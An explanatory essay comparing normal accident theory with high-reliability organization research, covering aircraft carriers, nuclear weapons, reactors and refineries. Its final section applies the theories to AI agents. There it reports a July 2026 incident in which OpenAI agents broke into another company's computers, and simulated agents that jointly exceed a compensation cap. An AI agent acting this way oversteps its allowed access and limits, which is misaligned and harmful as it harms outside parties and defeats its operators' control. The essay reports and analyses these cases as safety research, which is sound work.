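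There is better evidence that the crews needed practice. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. The crew managed, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

Very little of what the crews knew was written down. The manuals described single tasks in detail and listed actions that had caused trouble before, but they barely covered how the tasks fit together. The researchers doubted that any one person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved. An attempt to install a computer system on the Carl Vinson ran into this problem, because the system would have worked as planned only if somebody had entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran. A reviewer who read every manual on board would have learned little about whether or why the ship was safe.

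The findings from Diablo Canyon are much more limited. Roberts mentions the plant mainly as an example of an organization too entangled with its parent company, its regulator and local politics for a small team to study properly. Bourrier, who later did fieldwork there and at three other nuclear plants, found that workers often adjusted procedures informally at some plants but rarely at others. She attributed the difference to how each organization was designed.

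### A million settings

The best-documented example of carrier practice is operating the arresting gear. A landing aircraft catches a steel cable with its tail hook, and an arresting engine below the deck stops it. The crew has to set each of four engines for the weight of the incoming aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook off, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll over the end of the deck into the sea.

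The engines are in separate compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand. The teams report over a shared communications line, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners mostly listen for something that sounds wrong rather than follow the conversation.

By April 1987, when the Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing, its crew had made about a million individual equipment settings. According to Rochlin and colleagues, the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million settings, or one serious error in roughly 30 deployments of a single ship. This is plausible, since a clean record over a million settings is consistent with any rate up to about three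 in a million. But nobody recorded the errors that people caught in time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the listeners contributed.

The separate teams address one of Sagan's objections to redundancy, that a single cause can defeat every backup. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off all three newly installed oil plugs. Four teams in four compartments are unlikely to make the same slip at once. But the tower could give all four the same wrong instruction, so the Navy put further checks there.

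### Who decides when there is no time?

Perrow argued in his 1984 book that complex, tightly coupled systems need both central control and local judgment, and that no organization can provide both at once. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so people have to carry out responses that somebody at the top worked out and drilled in advance. Complexity produces trouble that nobody at the top foresaw, so the people closest to it need the freedom to investigate and improvise. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators followed a drilled rule about the pressurizer that was wrong for that leak. A dam can run on central control, a university can run on local judgment, and an assembly line can use either, but a nuclear plant needs both.

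An aircraft carrier is formally a steep military hierarchy, and the researchers expected its crew to run it strictly by the rules. During flight operations, however, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to stop flying immediately, without asking anyone. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praised one for being right.

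Roberts summarizes the pattern as deference to expertise. Higher-ranking people make the decisions in routine work, but as the tempo rises or an emergency begins, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem. A senior officer described the different arrangements to the researchers as overlays on the formal structure, and many officers changed roles several times in a busy day. The summary simplifies what the fieldwork found. Even when planning the next day's flights, with much less time pressure, officers argued with one another in person and by telephone, and a superior gave an order only in the rare case of deadlock.

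Central control continued through training, which taught everybody the same procedures and language so that people who decided separately would tend to make compatible decisions. This answers Perrow's dilemma because a crew that has practiced together needs fewer orders when time is short.

Dulac and colleagues object that sailors can only stop a landing, under conditions that are fairly simple to recognize, and cannot start something new. This is a strong objection, because the arrangement depends on stopping being safe. A sailor who halts flights by mistake usually wastes only some time and fuel. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such harmless choice, because cutting back the injection and leaving it on were both dangerous. Giving the most junior operator the right to act would not have helped him work out which action was safe.

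Dulac and colleagues also cite the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 as a warning against local decisions in complex systems. The people who designed the ship, designed the harbor, handled the cargo and set the timetable each made reasonable decisions without knowing how these affected the others. But those decisions came from separate offices over a long period, and nobody was following all of them. Carrier crews made local decisions on a shared line where a dozen people could hear a contradiction. The comparison suggests that local judgment is safe only when others can learn of it in time to object, which is much easier to arrange on one ship than across an industry.

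### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

Weick later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe, another organizational researcher, on what people in these organizations do from moment to moment. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes their 1999 paper with Obstfeld as a shift in focus from how such organizations are structured to how people in them think. They called this way of thinking collective mindfulness and divided it into five principles, three about noticing trouble early and two about containing it. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* illustrates each principle, mostly with examples from aviation.

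Preoccupation with failure means looking for small errors and treating them as information. In 2016 the Swedish manufacturer Saab warned operators of one of its airliners that some aircraft had circuit breakers of the wrong strength. Somebody asked what the worst result of a wrong breaker could be, rather than just having it replaced, and found that wires could overheat and possibly start a fire.

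People who are reluctant to simplify distrust the convenient explanation. When a circuit breaker trips in the cockpit, they assume something is wrong with the aircraft rather than with the breaker. The workers at the Fermi reactor did the opposite when they blamed their temperature sensors. Perrow's point about false alarms applies here, because the principle gives no guidance on how many of them are worth investigating. Organizations that can stop to investigate will find it much easier to follow.

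Sensitivity to operations means knowing how the work is going today, rather than how the plan describes it. One hospital administrator called managers to a meeting scheduled for several hours, ended it almost immediately, and told them to spend the free time on the wards talking to staff. Aircraft carriers do this with a shared line on which many people follow each landing as it happens.

Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from trouble that nobody predicted. The carriers did this in two ways, according to Rochlin and colleagues. Some units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over if another unit failed. Elsewhere, people learned jobs besides their own and could form a replacement team. This principle is the closest of the five to Perrow's advice, because spare capacity is a form of slack.

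The fifth, deference to expertise, turns the carriers' answer to the centralization dilemma into general advice. A captain of the Carl Vinson put it as "Every person can save the boat." At some airlines, junior crew members can use the set phrase "Captain, you must listen!" to warn of extreme danger without finding a polite way to contradict a superior.

Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that outsiders could assess an organization on these principles before it had a serious failure, which would be much better than waiting for the accident record. Testing whether the principles work would require scoring many organizations, good and bad, and comparing the scores with the accidents that followed. There were too few Berkeley studies for this, and they covered only organizations that already had good records. Understanding Society also notes that the list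 leaves out things that other accounts put first. Continuous training, for example, is prominent in Roberts's summary of the original findings but is not one of the five principles.

### Naval aircraft losses, 1954 and 2015

Writers support the carriers' methods by citing the fall in US Navy aircraft losses from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, which Flight Safety Australia reports from the Navy's own numbers. These counts cover the whole Navy and aren't adjusted for how much it flew, and its air fleet was much smaller in 2015. Even so, flying seems to have become far safer. If the Navy had flown only a tenth as many hours in 2015 as in 1954, its losses per hour would still have fallen by a factor of about eleven.

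Good crew habits are only one possible reason that aircraft carriers avoid accidents. After 1946 the Navy replaced the straight flight deck with an angled one, and added lenses to guide pilots down and radar to control the approach. On a straight deck, an aircraft that missed the cables headed for a barrier and the aircraft parked beyond it. The landing strip of an angled deck points off to the side, so a pilot who misses the cables can fly off and try again. In Perrow's terms, the Navy decoupled a failed landing from the rest of the deck.

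The Navy also changed to jets, which should have made landing more dangerous because they were faster and heavier. Rochlin and colleagues add that crews had to relearn their procedures at sea with each new piece of equipment, because no manual explained how to fit it into the existing routines. The equipment and the crews' skill therefore improved together, and comparing two yearly totals cannot separate their effects. The comparison also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the practices the Berkeley group described, since the group first went aboard thirty years after the earlier of the two years.

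### Were these systems complex and tightly coupled?

Dulac and colleagues argue that the organizations in the Berkeley studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. This is the most damaging objection to the studies. If it is correct, the organizations' good safety records support Perrow's theory.

They are most convincing about air traffic control. Besides the separation rules that loosened its coupling, its designers divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, set strict rules for handing aircraft between controllers, and reserved some airspace for particular kinds of flying. Rochlin and colleagues had already conceded much of this in a note to their article, writing that civil controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and that the five-mile rule errs broadly on the side of safety.

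The carriers are a harder case. Dulac and colleagues say that a carrier in peacetime has plenty of slack, because it can delay aircraft, send them elsewhere or cancel the day's flying. But the fieldwork describes a deck where events moved too quickly for anyone to consult a superior. One of the researchers tried to arrange aircraft on the crew's scale planning model and jammed them so badly that the real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side to free the deck. That looks like interactive complexity, at least to a beginner. Perhaps the coupling was tight within each landing and loose between landings, and the crews used the slack between landings to guard against problems during them.

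The second part of the objection is about knowledge. In a 1991 paper, La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations work with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their operations. Dulac and colleagues reply that, by definition, nobody understands Perrow's complex systems that well. They contrast the carriers with the space shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its 4,000 or so most critical components. Foam had been falling off its fuel tank for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why.

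The contrast with the shuttle is fair, but Dulac and colleagues overstate their evidence by turning "nearly full" knowledge into "perfect" knowledge. La Porte and Consolini were writing about the technology, and in the same passage they said that people feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything. According to the 1987 article, nobody on or off a carrier could know the content and order of every task. A crew can understand every machine on a ship and still be surprised by how two jobs affect each other, which is the kind of surprise Perrow had in mind.

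A third complaint is that safety was too easy a goal. According to Dulac and colleagues, a carrier's purpose in peacetime is to launch and land aircraft safely, so nothing competes with safety. Yet the researchers had seen the Navy pack its decks with as many aircraft as possible, although fewer would have been less dangerous to move. Dulac and colleagues themselves later say that the Navy could reduce accidents by landing aircraft more slowly and using only its most experienced pilots, but that this would interfere with training for combat. Their point about wartime is better, but they offer little evidence for it. One of their two examples, the Enterprise running aground, happened during an exercise off San Diego, and the other, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner, involved a cruiser rather than a carrier.

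Dulac and colleagues do not mention Diablo Canyon when they list the systems the group studied, although it is a nuclear plant and so would test Perrow's theory. A good record at one plant, however, is hardly enough to decide between his theory and high-reliability theory. Forty years at one reactor without a serious accident would still be consistent with an accident rate as high as 7 percent a year. Perrow did not expect system accidents to be frequent, so both theories predict that a well-run plant will probably go for decades without one.

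### What counts as high reliability?

In 1990, Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if there were tens of thousands of times when it could have failed catastrophically but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that it is hard to think of an organization that would not qualify. An airline that flew 500 times a day and crashed once a year would complete more than 180,000 safe flights a year, yet no regulator would let it continue. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over the same length of time, and they say aircraft carrier landings are relatively dangerous by this measure.

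Rochlin's six criteria, published in 1993, avoid this problem by defining these organizations by the demands on them. Whether an organization is in fact safe is then a question that can be investigated. For instance, the organizations must be safe to be allowed to continue, and must perform well at the same time. They also cannot rely on trial and error, because they may not get another try after the first error. Rochlin disliked the label "high reliability" and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

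Roberts admits that most of the research still begins by choosing organizations that the researchers think are, or should be, highly reliable. Perrow saw the reverse mistake in accident investigations, which overlook safe plants. The Berkeley researchers find cross-checking and constant training in safe organizations without checking whether dangerous ones have them too. Perrow also accused the group of getting too close to the people it studied, a risk for any researcher who lives on a ship with the crew. Sagan's 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety treated the two schools as rivals. La Porte said that his group's work followed on from Perrow's, but Perrow disagreed.

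The group also acknowledged that it had studied only parts of organizations, such as flight operations, and did not know how far their reliability extended to the rest. Roberts lists the pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, among recent failures, and the pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric, the company that ran both the power network and Diablo Canyon. The researchers also knew little about the history of the practices they saw, so some may have outlived their purpose. Roberts illustrates this with a story, probably untrue, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist held out. Nobody knew why until an old soldier explained that the habit dated from when someone had to hold the horses.

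### From a research project to a label

Rochlin wrote in 1996 that the Berkeley researchers' purpose was not to make things work better, but by then other people were turning their findings into advice. Bourrier describes how a list of features that the group had meant as a starting point became a set of minimum conditions for success, and then a marketing label that companies wanted for their public image. One writer presented it as a four-step model of quality management. People began to apply the term "high-reliability organization" to any organization whose work could endanger the public, although the group had reserved it for those in which society tolerates no failures. The researchers never considered NASA a high-reliability organization, so they and their engineering critics agree that the shuttle was a different kind of system.

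Hospitals became the most enthusiastic adopters of this approach after a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, *To Err Is Human*, drew attention to the number of patients who die from preventable errors. Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals study aircraft carriers crews* makes the usual argument that hospitals should copy what carrier crews do, because the Navy doesn't lose carriers even though each one is the size of a football field and full of fuel and bombs, with a reactor underneath and a crew of 18-year-olds.

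In a longer version of her article, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), Bourrier doubts that the comparison is useful. She thinks health care is probably not a high-reliability organization and never will be, because a hospital does not work like a nuclear plant or an airline. Individual carrier practices can still be worth borrowing if hospitals also reproduce the conditions that made them work. Hospitals already have a version of the arresting-gear check, in which a second nurse confirms a dose, but its results have been modest. The second nurse can simply copy the first, which the four teams on the Enterprise could not do because each worked in its own compartment.

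## What happens when the two theories are tested against accident records?

Perrow based his theory on an accident, while the Berkeley group based theirs on organizations that seldom had one, so each school began with evidence that suited its theory. A fairer test would check both theories' predictions against the same records. Sagan did this for the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

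### Rival predictions about nuclear weapons

Both theories can explain why no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. High-reliability theory credits good organization, while normal accident theory says system accidents are rare. Sagan therefore searched formerly classified archives for close calls, including several from the Cuban missile crisis, and examined how the organizations had behaved before and after them, which the two theories disagree about. The last column of the table draws on the book's conclusions and on Perrow's summary of them in *Accidents, Normal*.

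| | If high-reliability theory is right | If normal accident theory is right | What Sagan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Everyone puts it first | It competes with other goals | It lost out to group interests, pressure to produce and "macho" values |
| Backups | They make up for unreliable parts | They add hidden interactions | They did not make the system safe |
| Training | It prepares crews for emergencies | Nobody can train for what nobody imagined | It was often ineffective |
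| Near misses | People learn from them | People hide or misread them | Learning often did not happen, and some lessons made things worse |

The arsenal was a favorable case for high-reliability theory. Few organizations have had more money, stricter discipline or a better reason to avoid accidents, so failures there are stronger evidence against the theory than failures at a badly run chemical plant would be.

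The archives have the opposite bias to the Berkeley fieldwork, because they are full of days when something went wrong. Close calls show that backups and training sometimes failed, but not how often they worked.

### The bomber near Thule

On the night of November 24, 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, lost every link to the radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and England that watched for Soviet missiles. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, this meant either that an attack had begun or that several supposedly independent communication routes had failed at once. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A B-52 already in the air near Thule, in Greenland, then reached the radar station there by radio and could report back.

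Here redundancy worked as its supporters say it should. The aircraft was a different kind of channel from the telephone lines, so the fault that cut the lines did not affect it.

In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule and contaminated the surrounding area, though none of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan examined the crash in the chapter "Redundancy and Reliability". The aircraft was a safeguard against mistaking a broken link with the Thule radar station for an attack. If it had crashed into the station, headquarters would have lost the station and, at the same moment, the aircraft that could have explained the loss. If a bomb had also exploded, the evidence would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack, which would sensibly begin by destroying the radar. The safeguard could therefore have caused a very convincing false alarm.

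Defenders of high-reliability theory can point out that the bombs' safety systems worked, and that the United States stopped flying armed bombers around the clock the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. The halt looks like rapid learning, but Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that two other armed B-52s had already crashed, one at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and one on the Spanish coast in 1966, after colliding with a tanker aircraft. Counting from the first of these crashes, learning took seven years. The Pentagon kept the bombers in the air to deter a surprise attack, so the delay may reflect a choice more than a failure to understand the danger. Either way, it supports Sagan's finding that other goals competed with safety.

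How close Thule came to disaster is harder to settle. The false alarm would have required the aircraft to hit the station, and the worst version would also have required a nuclear explosion, which the bombs' designers had tried to prevent. Leveson and colleagues remark that readers can take Sagan's whole collection of cases as proof of either good luck or robust defenses. That is a fair point about the close calls, which by definition ended well, but it is less fair to his evidence about training and learning. An organization that draws the wrong lesson from a crash contradicts a prediction of high-reliability theory, whether or not the next crash is a disaster.

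### What eighty quiet years are worth

The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is still evidence, and the arithmetic for test runs without failures gives a rough measure of its strength. If the chance of such an explosion is r each year, the chance of having none in 80 years is (1 − r)^80.

| Yearly chance of an accidental explosion | Chance of none in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
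| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 2% |

The record all but rules out a yearly chance of 1 in 20. It favors an estimate of 1 in 10,000 over one of 1 in 100 by only about two to one, although a 1 in 100 chance each year would be a frightening risk. A reader who found Sagan's archival evidence even moderately persuasive could reasonably favor the 1 in 100 estimate.

Years without a catastrophe also prove little, because an accident needs the wrong surroundings to become one. The American gas releases that could have matched Bhopal are one example, and Perrow gave others in *Accidents, Normal*. A cloud of vapor large enough to destroy a Florida suburb never exploded, because it escaped at night when there were no cars around to ignite it. The chemical plant at Flixborough, England, did explode in 1974, but on a Saturday, when few workers were present and most of the townspeople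 were away shopping. About 3,000 people died when Italy's Vaiont dam failed without warning, but only a few died when an American dam failed after a few hours' notice. These examples are convincing, but they make the theory harder to test. If accidents can be common while catastrophes are rare, a low count of catastrophes is no longer evidence against it.

### "Inevitable" but rare, in reactor-years

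Perrow called system accidents inevitable but rare. Any event with a fixed chance above zero is almost certain to happen given enough time, so the testable part of his claim is the rate.

Nuclear power has the best-known record. Three accidents have melted or destroyed reactor cores at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years.

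| What to count | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | About 6,700 reactor-years |
| Reactors | 5 | 4,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents that look like system accidents | 1 | 20,000 reactor-years |

The last row depends on which accidents count as normal accidents. Perrow himself excluded Chernobyl. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to several reactors together, which looks like one outside cause defeating many safeguards, although it also showed how little slack the plant had. That leaves Three Mile Island, which Hopkins also disputes. One event in 20,000 reactor-years is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 3,600 to one in 800,000 reactor-years.

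Both schools can find support in these figures. At one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, a single reactor has about a 0.6 percent chance of a core accident over 40 years, while a group of 400 reactors has about a 91 percent chance of at least one. Calling an accident "inevitable" is therefore fair for the industry but misleading for a single plant, and the Berkeley researchers were studying single organizations. The calculation assumes a constant accident rate, which is doubtful because manufacturers and regulators changed equipment and training after 1979.

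In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen accidents and near accidents over five years, which would have been a good test if he had defined a near accident. No other American commercial reactor melted in that period. In 2001 he wrote that several other reactor accidents appeared to have been system accidents that stopped short of disaster. If so, counts of melted cores miss most of the relevant events, and researchers would have to agree on a definition before counting the rest.

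### Seventy refineries

Small accidents happen often enough at oil refineries for researchers to count them. A study by Frederick Wolf, then at Pacific Lutheran University, covered 70 U.S. refineries from 1993 to 1997. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that there had been very few tests of Perrow's theory since 1984.

*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Wolf measured complexity. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes and units meet and staff monitor flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of each, and knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index representing the largest number of states the refinery could be in. That number grows much faster than the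 number of parts, as it did for NIST's panel of switches.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, suggested that tight coupling in refineries may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the refining process. A refinery with few resources to spare has less slack in supplies, equipment and staff. If Wolf is right, two refineries with the same equipment can differ in coupling, and a chart that gives each industry one position cannot show that difference.

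Wolf counted accidental releases of hazardous substances at refineries and found more at those with fewer resources available. The relationship was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, meaning that a link this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred samples if no link existed. Sammarco reports the broader finding that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more releases, fires and explosions.

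A statistically significant effect can still be small. With 70 sites, a simple correlation of about 0.31 is enough to reach the 1 percent level, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between sites.

The results also fit explanations that don't involve surprising interactions. A refinery with twice as many valves will have about twice as many leaking valves, even if no valve affects another. A refinery short of money may have older pipes and fewer inspectors. Perrow would class most of the resulting leaks as component failure accidents. Wolf's outcome measure does not separate these from system accidents, so his data support the advice to avoid complex, underfunded refineries more than they support Perrow's explanation of why they are dangerous.

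Another analysis of the same refineries, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, allowed for differences in complexity and coupling. It also linked worker injuries to resource availability, but found that capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with either releases or injuries. Perrow's followers might take this to mean that adding safety equipment creates new problems. It could equally mean that companies spend most where they have had accidents, which would hide any benefit, or that 70 refineries are too few to detect a modest benefit.

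Sammarco tested whether complexity makes a system harder to understand, a step that Wolf's data leave out. Thirty-two people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system, half of them in each order, and then rated it. They rated the system as less predictable, observable and usable as its complexity rose. Five of the 15 measures of complexity that Sammarco had proposed tracked the ratings. The experiment did not measure accidents, but it supports the claim that complexity confuses operators, using measures that he could calculate from a specification before anyone built the system.

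### Hopkins's objections

*The limits of normal accident theory* (Hopkins, 1999) argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its terms are too poorly defined to determine which accidents it covers. It also argues that the theory is wrong in some crucial respects, that then-recent efforts to extend it really replace it, and that it is of very little use for policy.

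Perrow himself gave the best evidence that his theory covers few accidents when he classed Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez as avoidable rather than normal accidents. Less famous accidents often fall outside the theory too. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies it to a collision between two trains at Åsta. The line had a single track and no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal, so one mistake was enough to cause a collision. A similar collision had happened in 1975, and several people had warned of another. These cases limit the theory's reach but don't refute it, since Perrow had said that component failure accidents were far more common.

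The vagueness of Perrow's terms is a more serious defect. According to Leveson and colleagues, Perrow puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet both have excellent safety records. He puts mining in a safer part of his chart, though it has historically been very dangerous. Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Perrow's chart ranks systems by their vulnerability to system accidents, and most mining deaths have other causes. Their example of dangerous refineries and chemical plants also fails, because Perrow listed chemical plants separately from ordinary manufacturing, near nuclear plants. But they also quote a footnote in which Perrow admitted that he may have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. He called this a "possible circularity" and said that others would have to test the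 scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

A gas blowout under Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, shows how analysts can honestly rate the same system differently. The planners considered the well somewhat complex but the job neither especially complex nor dangerous. Once the crew lost control of the well, the problems began to interact. The crew needed drilling mud to stop the gas, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas rising through the sea, and the crew had shut down the main power for the pumps to avoid igniting it. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling can change quickly during an accident. This is probably true, but it makes the theory harder to test. An analyst who rates the platform before the blowout will record an accident in a moderately complex system, while one who rates it afterwards will record an accident that supports Perrow's theory.

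Hopkins's complaint about replacement is relevant to books like Sagan's. Perrow welcomed the group interests and limited rationality that Sagan emphasized as additional reasons why accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. But if rivalry between military units explains why nobody learned from a crash, it is unclear what complexity and coupling add to the explanation. The Thule case provides a partial answer, since the false alarm would have come from a hidden connection between two safeguards even without any rivalry.

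The objection about policy seems the weakest, because slack and separation also stop ordinary failures from spreading. They are therefore useful well beyond the system accidents that Perrow's theory explains, even if those accidents are so rare that preventing them alone would save few lives.

### Accidents that began in the software contract

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) argues that the decisions that matter most for safety are made when officials write the contract for a weapon and engineers design its software. Both theories start years later, after the military has begun to use the weapon. The US military has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which requirements, design, coding and testing follow in order. The people who will use the system see it near the end, when changing it is expensive.

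In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment, pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The system went into service without it, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different times in their heads or on paper. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

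Perrow's followers explain the mistake differently. Aegis may have given the airliner a new tracking number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard about a plane that really was descending. Ding replies that designers should have anticipated the danger of changing numbers automatically and at least made the system alert the operator. The dispute resembles the one over the memo Michelson wrote before the Three Mile Island accident.

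Other cases fit Perrow's theory less well. In 1991 a Patriot air defense system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because its timing had drifted during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and a third allied aircraft destroyed a battery whose radar had locked on to it. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training.

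High-reliability theory does poorly with the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's captain had got used to running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automatic functions. The Berkeley researchers had counted experienced people's freedom to work around procedures as a source of safety, but here it increased the danger.

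For contrast, Ding describes the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, had developed the flight-scheduling tool in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team made several repairs within 12 hours while consulting people on site. Ding admits that this was one mission, and that a mishap would have had milder consequences than in the other cases.

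Ding chose the three main accidents because other writers had used them to illustrate the older theories, which makes the test harder for his own. He also has some protection against hindsight, because a government audit listed weaknesses in the testing of Aegis. The audit appeared three weeks after the airliner was destroyed, but the auditors had finished their interviews that March. The main gap is that he does not examine software that was developed with the waterfall method and ran for years without an accident. Since the method is typical of US military software, most accidents would involve it even if it caused none of them. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators.

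Ding only partly reconciles the two theories. He suggests that poor acquisition can both produce complex, tightly coupled systems and prevent crews from developing the habits of a high-reliability organization, so that the two theories describe later effects of the same cause. This is plausible for the cases he gives, but it does not settle whether a well-acquired system that is complex and tightly coupled would still have system accidents.

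### What would refute each theory?

The claims in Perrow's theory differ greatly in how they can be tested. No observation could refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually, because any period without one may have been too short. Sagan's publisher summarizes his warning as a claim of this kind, that a serious accident will occur "over the long run, when we least expect it".

Perrow's claim that complexity and coupling raise the risk of system accidents can be tested. Engineers who do not know the accident record would have to score a range of designs on both properties and compare only systems with similar hazards, as Leveson and colleagues recommend. If designs with high scores had no more system accidents than those with low scores, Perrow would be wrong about the causes. Wolf's index is the closest anyone in this literature has come to such a score, but it covers only refineries.

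Investigators can also look for earlier written warnings to test whether such accidents are unforeseeable. The memos before Three Mile Island and the known faults in the Patriot are evidence against Perrow. If searches kept finding warnings that specific, almost no accidents would still count as unforeseeable. A fair test of his theory would also count the false alarms.

There would be evidence against high-reliability theory if outsiders rated organizations on training, attention to small errors and the other practices the theory emphasizes, and the high scorers then had serious accidents as often as low scorers running similar technology. The ratings have to be made before the accidents. If an organization needs a nearly clean record to qualify as highly reliable, as in Roberts's 1990 definition, it can lose the label after an accident, and the failure then doesn't count against the theory.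 Perrow admitted a similar circularity in normal accident theory.

Serious accidents are too rare for a direct test of the two theories. If good practice halved the rate of core accidents and half of the world's reactors followed it, two thirds of the accidents would happen at the other half. It would take about 70 accidents to reliably distinguish that from an even split. At a rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, 400 reactors would take more than a thousand years to have that many.

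Researchers therefore have to use smaller events, as Wolf did, and assume that small and large accidents have similar causes. Perrow's distinction between component failures and system accidents is a reason to doubt that assumption. A refinery study could reduce the problem by first having engineers sort the releases by whether each followed a path in the plant's own hazard analysis. The engineers would not know which refinery each release came from. If Perrow is right, releases that the hazard analysis missed should rise with complexity much faster than those it included.

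## Do plans written and carried out by AI systems fit the theory?

Refineries have run long enough for researchers to count their accidents, but AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or making payments, have a much shorter record. Most people who apply Perrow's theory to agents have therefore asked whether agents have the features he listed. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and enough is public about the accident to check the theory against it.

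### The first applications

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Nobody can fully inspect a machine-learning system or prove how it will behave. In markets, cyberspace and war, such systems act too fast for a person to stop them, and their owners have goals besides safety. Monitors and automatic fail-safes add more parts to the system, which was Perrow's objection to safeguards. Maas also thought people might not recognize a near accident in an AI system, because it is unclear what one would look like.

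He allowed an exception for decisions that are not closely tied to irreversible physical results. A biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences does harm, but courts act on its advice slowly, which leaves time to find the errors. A plan falls under the same exception until somebody approves it, because it can't do harm while it is under review. How tightly coupled it becomes depends on what can happen once it starts.

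In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) thought AI systems were already highly complex and expected them to become tightly coupled later, when different algorithms began to interact directly. They concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time. A period without accidents could not refute that conclusion, but their forecast about coupling was easier to check. It has held up well, as companies increasingly divide work among agents that pass tasks and results to one another.

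Research on groups of AI agents began mostly with hypotheses. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), a typical example, starts from the claim that even perfectly behaved agents can fail together because of feedback, the shape of their network and their collective incentives. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov worked through imagined scenarios, including a power grid run by trading agents. Some experimental support comes from a study described in *The CASE Framework* (2026), in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games. The groups developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed those biases.

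The closest work to plan review is by Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, who built five small simulated companies staffed by agents. In one of them, five service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each may grant some compensation without approval, and the company caps the total. If, for example, each agent may grant $40 and the cap is $100, three payments exceed the cap even though every agent followed its own rule and the customer was satisfied. A test that checked only whether the agents finished the task would count this as a success.

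Ma and colleagues list 13 risks of this kind, including agents that approve one another's requests and summaries that lose a warning. They count an interaction failure only when the record of a run shows that a company rule was broken and which contact between agents contributed. They report that these failures recur, but they designed the simulations to contain the risks, so the results do not show how common such failures are in real companies. The cap is also an easy case, because its designers knew about the rule and could have shown every agent a running total.

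### Which features come with the AI, and which do people choose?

AI agents have some of the features on Perrow's list because of how the technology currently works, while others depend on how people set the agents up.

| Perrow's feature | What comes with the AI system | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
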